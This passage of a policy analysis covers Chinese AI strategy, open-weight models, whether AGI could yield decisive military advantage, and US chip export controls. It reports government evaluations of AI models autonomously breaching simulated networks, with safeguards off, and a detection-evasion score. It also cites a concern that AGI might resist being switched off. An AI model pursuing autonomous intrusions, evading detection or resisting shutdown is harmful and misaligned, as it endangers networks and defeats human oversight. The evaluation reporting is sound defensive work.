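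Xi Jinping gave his fullest public speech on AI on 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and wanted "all sectors and businesses" to benefit. He praised AI Plus and did not mention reaching AGI or superintelligence first. He also promised to give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years and to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

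Xi called for measures to prevent "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. She says he may not mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. For the party, control can also refer to censorship, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, sounded far more combative in an article published on 13 September. He called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition", according to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*, and said China must have independent control of key technologies. He worried about foreign spies, American models that can hack Chinese infrastructure, and propaganda that could weaken the party. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns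 AI could threaten political stability* (2026) also reports his complaint that leading countries may "monopolize" technical standards and build closed systems.

Chen describes a rivalry, but a state can compete fiercely in technology without trying to build superintelligence first. His main demand is that foreigners shouldn't be able to cut China off or attack it. A security minister would also be expected to look for threats in a new technology, much as the industry ministry would look for uses in factories.

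### Company ambitions and military interest

Some Chinese company leaders do want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long described it as his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. According to Mint (2026), Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He called this the "Touch High Project" and promised to spend billions of dollars on making such systems safe.

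Tang's plan sounds like a step towards an intelligence explosion, and it weakens any claim that nobody in China is interested in one, but it is a company's plan rather than the government's. Alibaba expects to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, by Chan's figures, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Ambitious speeches also help companies recruit researchers and attract investors, in China as much as in the United States.

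Beijing can turn a company's ambition into a national project. When Anthropic released Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, alarmed Chinese officials pushed domestic developers to match it, and in August Z.ai said it had. The episode shows how quickly the government can move when it sees a military threat, but officials were reacting to a specific ability that an American company already had.

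The armed forces have their own reasons to want AI. China's 2019 defence white paper said that war was becoming "intelligentized", and Chen wrote in September that the war with Iran had shown how better technology gives an advantage on the battlefield. In April he had published a long editorial on military AI in *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). AI can help with targeting, cyberattacks and drone swarms without being AGI, so military interest is weak evidence of whether China is racing towards AGI. But adoption includes adoption by the armed forces, so a Chinese focus on adoption rather than AGI would not reassure Taiwan.

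### Is the race mainly an American story?

In *The most dangerous fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues mostly agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. Much of that talk has come from American technology companies, which gain from public money and light regulation.

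A version of this argument also appears in Chinese state media. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article by Edemilson Paraná, describes American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance as a security dilemma. The argument suits Beijing because it makes American export controls look like the cause of the problem, but it is still a reasonable description of what happened after 2022.

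Congressional investigators believe China's government is determined to achieve dominance. In April 2025 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal", according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. The Commission's *Two Loops* argues that China's cheap open models and its factories reinforce each other. Companies use the models in factories, warehouses and robots, the machines produce data, and developers use the data to improve the models. The Commission calls the result a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", according to The News International's *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

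Some Chinese commentators talk about leadership just as openly. Tian (2025), who heads a think tank, wrote on a state broadcaster's website that Britain led the first industrial revolution and America the second, and that breakthroughs in AI and robotics would let China lead the next. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally.

Much of this disagreement comes from using "the race" for two different contests. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China is racing to superintelligence, while the congressional evidence mostly concerns market share, technical standards, dependence on Chinese products and cyberattacks. A government could want to lead the world in all of these and still regard superintelligence as an American obsession, and on the public evidence this best describes Beijing's policy. There is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but not that it will do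 anything to build superintelligence first.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" has become harder to defend now that Tang is promising self-improving AI and Chen is calling AI the main battleground. China's shortage of advanced chips also makes its behaviour hard to interpret. Chan says the country's emphasis on efficiency and adoption reflects this shortage as well as Beijing's priorities. A government that can't win a contest of computing power would be sensible to stress adoption whatever it wanted most, and it might change course if it had more chips.

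### Free models as a means of influence

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces the practice to late 2022, when American chip controls and ChatGPT arrived within two months of each other and Chinese developers scrambled to respond. A company with little money and no foreign reputation could find users by giving its model away.

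Many of those users are American. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens its American customers requested came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure doesn't show that Chinese models have a majority of the American market, since many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it also leaves out everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. Much of the appeal is price, as American models can cost up to 30 times more per token.

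In November the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on this trade, after questioning Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The committees compare the trade to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to provide $5 billion to remove Chinese equipment. An AI model may be harder to trace, because a developer can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

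The committees call this a deliberate strategy. They cite a State Council order to create an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning customers would find it hard to leave. State investors and subsidised computing help the developers survive heavy losses.

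Xi describes the same policy as generosity. He called for "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and presented China as a provider of international public goods that would keep poorer countries from being left behind. Both accounts can be true, since a free model can help a hospital in Kenya and also make the hospital more likely to buy a Chinese cloud service later. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists selling Chinese cloud infrastructure as one long-term aim, along with gaining prestige and undercutting the American laboratories. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* adds that open models widen the market for Chinese chips and hedge against American bans.

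Beijing can't switch off a copy of an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded, which limits the model's use as a tool of coercion. An American company can cut off a foreign customer much more easily by closing its account. China's leverage comes from the next version, the terms of its licence, and the chips and cloud services that work best with it. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

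Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system could have hidden flaws. He is more worried that American companies can't match the price of Chinese models. Cursor's case suggests that customers can still switch away from them. It built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which develops its own models, and a small firm without a rich owner would find switching more expensive.

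The committees want the government to support a national open-weight programme, with public computing power and access to American frontier models for training. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* notes that both governments' AI plans already call for open models. So the United States also has an adoption policy, but the race to AGI can undermine it, because a laboratory that spends billions to stay ahead has little reason to give its best model away.

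### How to recognise a race to AGI

A state racing to AGI would behave differently from one seeking adoption and self-reliance, though not in every respect. Building its own chip industry, for example, would help with either aim. These signs would be more informative:

| | Racing to AGI | Seeking adoption and self-reliance | China by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official targets** | Dates for new abilities, such as automated AI research | Numbers of firms and people using AI | Adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 |
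| **Scarce chips** | The state gives most of them to one or two laboratories | Factories, ministries and cloud companies get a large share | Several laboratories complain of shortages |
| **Best models** | Developers keep them secret | Developers publish or sell them | Many published, with restrictions under discussion |
| **Self-improving AI** | The state orders and funds it | The state leaves it to companies | Z.ai has announced a project |

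If American controls loosened or Chinese factories improved, Beijing would have to choose who got the extra chips, and its choice would probably be the best test of whether it is racing to build AGI. Sending most of them to one secret project while AI Plus lacked enough would be strong evidence of a race. Sending them to cloud companies would be weaker evidence against one, because the government could take over their data centres later.

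An end to open-weight releases would be easier to see but harder to interpret. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina collection, gives two ordinary reasons companies might stop: larger models cost more to train, so companies need the revenue, and more capable models are more dangerous to release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* notes that observers have been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but the releases have continued. If they stopped, Washington would need to know whether the companies were selling the new models or hiding them. Selling a model to the public, even at a high price, would look much more like a business decision than a secret bid for superintelligence.

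## Would AGI give one state a decisive military advantage?

A secret bid for superintelligence would alarm a rival mainly because of its possible military uses. AI could help armed forces break into enemy networks, invent weapons faster, field large numbers of uncrewed machines, or find targets and make decisions more quickly. But to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leading state would have to deploy these abilities before rivals adapted, and then overcome their nuclear weapons.

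### Cyber operations

New software can be used in cyber operations almost immediately, because the software is the weapon and nobody has to build a factory to produce it. A model that can find flaws in computers and write the code to exploit them can attack thousands of networks at once. Spies still have to learn which networks matter and find a way into those with no internet connection.

The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which a model must carry out a complete attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success in April 2026, on a range that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results from a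 newer version of the same Anthropic model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that AISI announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range so far.

| Range | Network | Defences | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | A company, captured in 32 steps | None active | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts, later 6 of 10. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
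| **Cooling Tower** | An industrial control system | None active | Mythos Preview: no success at first, later 3 of 10 |
| **Zero Energy** | A company with strong security and no planted weakness | Automated protection, no human defenders | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

On Zero Energy, the models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research department. Without any hints from AISI on how to do this, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours, possibly for a single run, and adds that AISI had spent five months preparing the range.

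The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one important Windows protection, and no security team was watching. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models skip the outer layer of machines by forging connections that seemed to come from inside the network. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget or a human helper could improve them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, thinks it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test is no evidence that they could get past a capable security team.

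Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found that the model could not break into fully hardened targets. It was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. Detection matters for military use because defenders who notice an intruder can remove it before it does damage. People also monitor military command networks, and an attacker may get only one try.

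Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week trial, AISI staff had several models search a copy of AISI's research platform for mistakes, then fixed the ones they found. A lead may also be short. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because they trail the frontier by four to six months. A state with the best hacking model would therefore have to use it fairly soon to benefit from its lead, and each attack would show the victim what to repair.

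In his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that if both sides are good at hacking, neither can be sure its own systems will work in a war, which should make starting one less attractive. He worries more about a state that can remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's, though he doesn't know whether that is realistic.

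### Faster weapons research

The billions of automated scientists that Aschenbrenner envisions would search through materials, engine designs and guidance software far faster than people can. But somebody would still have to build a prototype, find out why it fails, set up a factory and train soldiers. Fearon points out that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms would require thousands of small decisions by people and organisations that want different things.

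A weapon might need four years of design, three of testing and three of production and training. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4. A rival that gets the same AI six months later, but needs only five years for the other steps, would have its weapon after 5.9 years, half a year before the first state. This is why Fearon thinks the most important military effect of AGI may be on the efficiency of the arms industry, which depends heavily on how well a country is run.

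The later steps don't have to be slow, though. The United States went from the first controlled nuclear chain reaction to a tested weapon in less than three years, because it was at war and spent heavily on the bomb. AI might also speed up testing and manufacturing through better simulations and robots.

Rivals can respond by stealing the designs or copying what they see. They can watch tests of large missiles by satellite and start work on a defence before the missiles enter service. A new pathogen would be easier to develop in secret, but a state that released one might infect its own population.

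### Large numbers of autonomous forces

A remote-controlled drone needs a pilot and a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Software that navigates and picks targets by itself removes both limits, so one officer could send out hundreds of drones. Copying the software costs almost nothing, but every drone still needs a motor, a battery and a warhead. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

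The need for hardware could work against the country with the best models. China makes most of the world's small drones and dominates the supply of the rare-earth magnets in their motors. If both countries had good enough software, the one with more factories would probably have the larger force.

Defenders can use drones too, along with guns, decoys and mines. Fearon guesses that once several states have AGI, better targeting will favour the defence, because attackers have to cross open ground. Recent wars fit this view but don't prove it. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh from an enemy that had few good ones, and helped Ukraine hold off Russia in a war where both sides use them heavily. An attacker might do very well while only it had the new technology.

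### Better intelligence and command

Armies collect more images, intercepted signals and reports than their analysts can review. AI can sort this material, suggest targets and shorten the time between spotting a target and striking it. In the clearest example of a frontier model being used in war, planners picked 1,000 Iranian targets in a day with Maven and Claude.

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017, so reaching that point took almost nine years. The next improvement could come much faster, because an army that already has the data links, secure computers and trained officers can replace one model with a better one in weeks or months.

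The Iran figure measures how quickly the planners worked, not whether they chose the right targets or how much the strikes achieved. Iran was also far less able than China to attack the satellites and networks that such a system relies on.

Evidence about China is thinner, partly because it has not fought a major war since 1979. In 2024, researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they built from one of Meta's open-weight models. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI. These examples show interest and some technical skill, but not that ordinary Chinese units use such systems.

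An enemy can counter better intelligence with camouflage, false signals and decoys, or by acting at random. Fearon imagines a general who privately tosses a coin to choose among several lines of attack. No AI could predict the choice before the order went out. The Shenzhen promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would also limit how much AI could speed up command, if both sides kept it.

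### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Even if a state succeeded in any of these areas, a nuclear power it attacked could still destroy its cities. Nuclear powers protect themselves by keeping some missiles where an enemy can't easily find them, on submarines and on trucks that move around on land. Rendall and colleagues report a worry that AI could locate both the submarines and the trucks, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. It might also disrupt the system that passes on the order to launch.

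A submarine makes faint noises and slightly disturbs the water, but no single sensor can follow it reliably across an ocean. AI might locate it by combining weak signals from seabed microphones, underwater drones and satellites. It could search for mobile launchers by combining satellite pictures with radio signals and records of past movements. For missile defence, it would have to tell warheads from decoys within minutes and direct the interceptors.

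Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could make any of this dependable. The attacker would have to hit everything at about the same time, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation it could never rehearse against the real enemy. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much uncertain data may be beyond any computer. The defender can make the task harder by adding decoys.

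Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines did become easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake. Qinghai Lake is only about 30 metres deep, so the suggestion is more useful as an illustration than as a practical plan.

Fearon expects governments to separate their nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and to protect radio messages with encryption and printed tables of random codes. Printed codes seem a wiser choice after the American agencies' December announcement about encryption. No computer can break a message encrypted with a truly random code that is used only once, although a spy can still steal the code. Even a successful attack would probably disable the command system only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before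 the defender restored it.

Missile defence faces the most countermeasures. A country can fire missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys, or deliver its bombs some other way. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon also thinks a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's territory in advance. He notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against Russian airfields.

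These replies depend on the defender having time. A navy needs years to build more submarines, but it can send more of those it already has to sea within weeks, and an army can scatter its launchers in days. In an intelligence explosion that lasted only months, a country would have to rely on such quick measures. It might also put its missiles on alert to launch at the first warning of an attack, which could start a nuclear war by mistake. Fearon accepts that attempts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers.

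He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, and he objects that no policy makes sense if people may credit AGI with any power they like. That objection is reasonable, but some of the limits he places on AGI are also guesses. He has good grounds for saying that it can't break the laws of physics, but much weaker grounds for saying how well it could find a submarine.

### The arithmetic of eight submarines

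Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a probability *p* of destroying each one, independently of the others. Then

chance of destroying all eight = *p*⁸

If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each of a country's eight submarines, it has a 43% chance of destroying them all. If its chance against each submarine is 99%, the chance of destroying them all is 92%, which still leaves an 8% chance that at least one survives to fire at the attacker's cities. To have a 99% chance of destroying all eight, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.87% against each. If the country also has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance against each submarine and each launcher, the chance of destroying everything falls to 34%.

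A small nuclear force is much more exposed. Britain has four missile submarines but normally keeps only one on patrol, and an enemy can easily find a submarine in port. If an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying the one at sea, it would have close to a 90% chance of destroying the whole force.

The formula also assumes that the submarines share no weakness. They might all have the same noisy pump or faulty software, and an attacker who discovered it could find the whole fleet. In the extreme case, there is a 90% chance that the attacker's method works against every submarine and a 10% chance that it works against none. The chance of losing any particular submarine is still 90%, but the chance of losing all eight rises from 43% to 90%. AI may be very good at finding such weaknesses, which makes this a serious problem for Fearon's argument that too many separate things would have to go right.

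An attack that relies on one weakness shared by all the enemy's submarines would still be risky. If each of eight submarines had a one-in-ten chance of surviving, and those chances were independent, all eight would survive about once in 100 million attacks. If their survival depended entirely on the shared weakness, all eight would survive one attack in ten. The attacker might not know the true odds, since it couldn't fully test the method on the enemy's fleet. Defenders can reduce the danger by using several types of submarine and keeping bombers and mobile launchers, because the same flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

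### What an advantage could still win

Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and a weaker country that cares more can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and American superiority hasn't persuaded it to give them up.

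If Fearon is right, the economic growth that AGI might bring would not let either the United States or China conquer the other. AGI could still matter greatly in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, and in disputes that neither side considers worth losing a city over. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could reduce the danger by hiding and moving its missiles, if it had time. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and losing such a war would be decisive for it whatever happened between the United States and China.

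### Five problems, and the fear of a sixth

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, took a wider view of the dangers. His Senate testimony draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND, and lists these problems:

1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to respond with one of its own.
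2. **Systemic shifts.** Wide use of AGI might change the balance of power, for instance by making forces easier to find or by favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones.
3. **Empowered non-experts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" and explain to amateurs how to make dangerous weapons.
4. **Artificial entities.** AGI might act independently and resist attempts to switch it off.
5. **Instability.** Countries racing to build AGI might misjudge each other and end up at war.

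Only two of the problems, wonder weapons and systemic shifts, could give one state power over another. On systemic shifts, Mitre agrees with Ding that adopting a technology has usually mattered more than inventing it. Fearon considers neither problem likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more about non-experts, because if AGI let anyone make a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. An American lead over China would do little to prevent that. Fearon says he has no considered view on artificial entities, so his case against racing does not address the danger that many other opponents of a race fear most.

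Fear of a decisive advantage could cause instability even if no state has one. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than how close anyone is to building it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. If Chinese commanders wrongly believed that American AI could find their submarines, they might want to launch before they lost them, and American commanders who knew this might want to strike first.

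Such a belief would be hard to correct, because the United States can't prove that it has no way of finding Chinese submarines, and would keep quiet if it had one. Bessent's claim that nothing would matter if China won also gives Chinese planners a reason to wonder what America expects from winning. Sarah Kreps suggests that faster and more open progress towards AGI could shorten the dangerous period of uncertainty. But competitors have strong reasons to hide their progress, and Miles Brundage warns that speed leads them to cut corners on safety.

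### Signs that a lead is becoming military power

Higher scores on current tests would not show that a lead in AI had become usable military power. In cyber operations, stronger evidence would be a model that beat a skilled human security team, stayed hidden for weeks and reached systems with no internet connection. Its access would also have to last longer than the victim took to find and repair the flaws. A jump in Irregular's evasion score from about 50% to nearly 100% would be an early warning.

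The best measure of an advantage in weapons research is the time from an idea to a trained unit with a working weapon. If the leading state cut that time from ten years to two, it could go through several generations of weapons while a slower rival finished one. Evidence of an advantage in autonomous forces would include production figures and exercises in which the machines kept working under heavy jamming. Exercises could also test AI in command, provided the opposing side could use decoys and change its tactics. They would need to measure how often commanders won, because faster decisions alone would be of little use.

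A navy could test a method of finding submarines on its own fleet. Repeated success against crews who knew about the method and were trying to evade it would be strong evidence that it works, but the navy would almost certainly keep the results secret. Outsiders might notice only a rival's reaction, such as submarines staying close to home, more mobile launchers or missiles on higher alert. Even that would be ambiguous, since governments also do these things for other reasons. China, for example, was already expanding its nuclear forces years before any AI model could break into a simulated company network.

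## Does control of advanced chips keep a state ahead?

A lead in AI helps an army only if it lasts long enough for the army to use it. The United States tries to preserve its lead mainly through export controls, which legally limit the sale abroad of chips, chipmaking equipment or access to them. It has many times more AI computing power than China, partly because of these controls, but the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only months.

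### Who has the chips

No government publishes an inventory of its country's AI chips, so analysts have to estimate the number. One way is to add up known data centres. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. This method works badly for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), using data from the research institute Epoch AI, treats its Chinese figures as a minimum because they cover only verified systems.

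Another method is to track chips through customs records and estimates of Chinese production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* does this and finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The method counts chips in buildings that nobody has identified, but it can miss shipments that smugglers hide or mislabel.

Analysts can also count by owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google alone had about a quarter, equal to around five million Nvidia H100s. The two figures, 72% by location and 71% by owner, are close partly by coincidence. The owner figure includes Google's chips in Finland but excludes Elon Musk's chips in Tennessee, whereas the location figure does the opposite.

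Analysts usually measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. They convert another chip into this unit by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

Smuggling makes China's total uncertain, but its share of the world's AI computing power is probably small even if the high estimate of smuggling is right. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's figures imply that legal imports and Chinese factories supplied about 1.2 million more, and that the whole world had about 22 million. China would then have had 8% to 9% of the total. If smugglers brought in 1.6 million, its share would have been about 13%.

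Epoch estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first started with indictments and press reports, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents left legal channels. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases, Epoch got about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each one seems to sell, which gave about 700,000. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that goes undetected, which in Epoch's model could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

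These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, but they show how large the gap is for chips located in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By these figures, Colossus 2 has more than half as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025.

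### Huawei against Nvidia

Chris McGuire, a former American official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that what matters is the quality of a country's chips multiplied by their quantity, since a large number of reasonably good chips can do the work of fewer excellent ones. Huawei is behind on both. Epoch AI estimates the following for 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip compared** | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
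| **Peak speed, 4-bit operations a second** | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| **Data read from memory each second** | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| **Price** | About $20,000 (a guess) | About $40,000 |
| **AI chips made in 2026, all types** | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| **Combined power, in H100-equivalents** | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much arithmetic, so their total computing power is less than 4% of that of Nvidia's chips. The comparison leaves out Google's own chips and those of smaller Chinese companies such as Cambricon.

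Huawei's chips look more competitive on memory speed. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and it often sits idle waiting for them. If Epoch's guess about the price is right, the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei's chips are therefore more competitive for running models than for training them. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, which makes up for some of its chips' weakness but uses more electricity.

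But memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. The fastest kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is made of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to the processor. Epoch thinks China will make enough HBM in 2026 for only about 240,000 Ascend chips. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and roughly 510,000 will depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

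The processors themselves are difficult too. SMIC, which makes them, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. It could compensate with bigger chips, but a single defect can ruin one, and bigger chips catch more defects:

share that work = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

At a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of chips measuring 6.65 square centimetres would work, compared with 45% of those measuring 4 square centimetres. This is probably why Huawei's newest design switched from pieces of about the larger size to pieces of about the smaller size.

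All these forecasts assume that China won't build its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, before 2030. If it did, or if SMIC obtained foreign ones, Huawei would catch up faster.

### Four years of changing rules

The United States can control chips made in Taiwan because its rules also cover foreign products that depend on American technology. A company that wants to export a controlled chip must ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. The outcome depends largely on whether BIS starts from a presumption of refusal.

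The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. The rule restricted chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with each other, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. On 17 October 2023 BIS announced that it would instead look at "performance density", or computing power relative to a chip's size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The Federal Register published the official text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), on 25 October. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has little computing power but fast memory.

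The Bureau of Industry and Security then extended its controls to a chip component, high-bandwidth memory, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), published on 5 December. On 16 January 2025, it published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which introduced new checks for chip factories and packaging firms. The need for such checks is clear from a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, which found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

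On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its most ambitious chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three groups. A small group of allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none, and everyone else faced national caps on computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) puts India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the middle group. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The unenforced rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

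The administration was less consistent about China. In April 2025 it required a licence to export the H20 there, after China had already bought almost $18 billion worth. Epoch counts those chips as only 220,000 H100-equivalents, so buyers had paid over $80,000 per H100-equivalent, far more than an H100 costs. They presumably wanted the H20's fast memory for running models, which H100-equivalents don't measure. In July the administration agreed to allow sales, but Beijing then restricted purchases of the H20.

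On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain more powerful chips going to China, including Nvidia's H200. The conditions in the Federal Register require the exporter to show that Chinese orders won't use factory capacity needed for American customers, and the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. Shipments of a product to China also can't exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

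The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Under the cap, though, Nvidia would first have to ship six million H200s to American customers, and it sold only 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025. The paper is right about how valuable these chips would be to China, but three million is far more than the rule seems to allow.

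### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could generally rent them in a country such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this on 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had criticised Commerce for doing too little about diverted chips.

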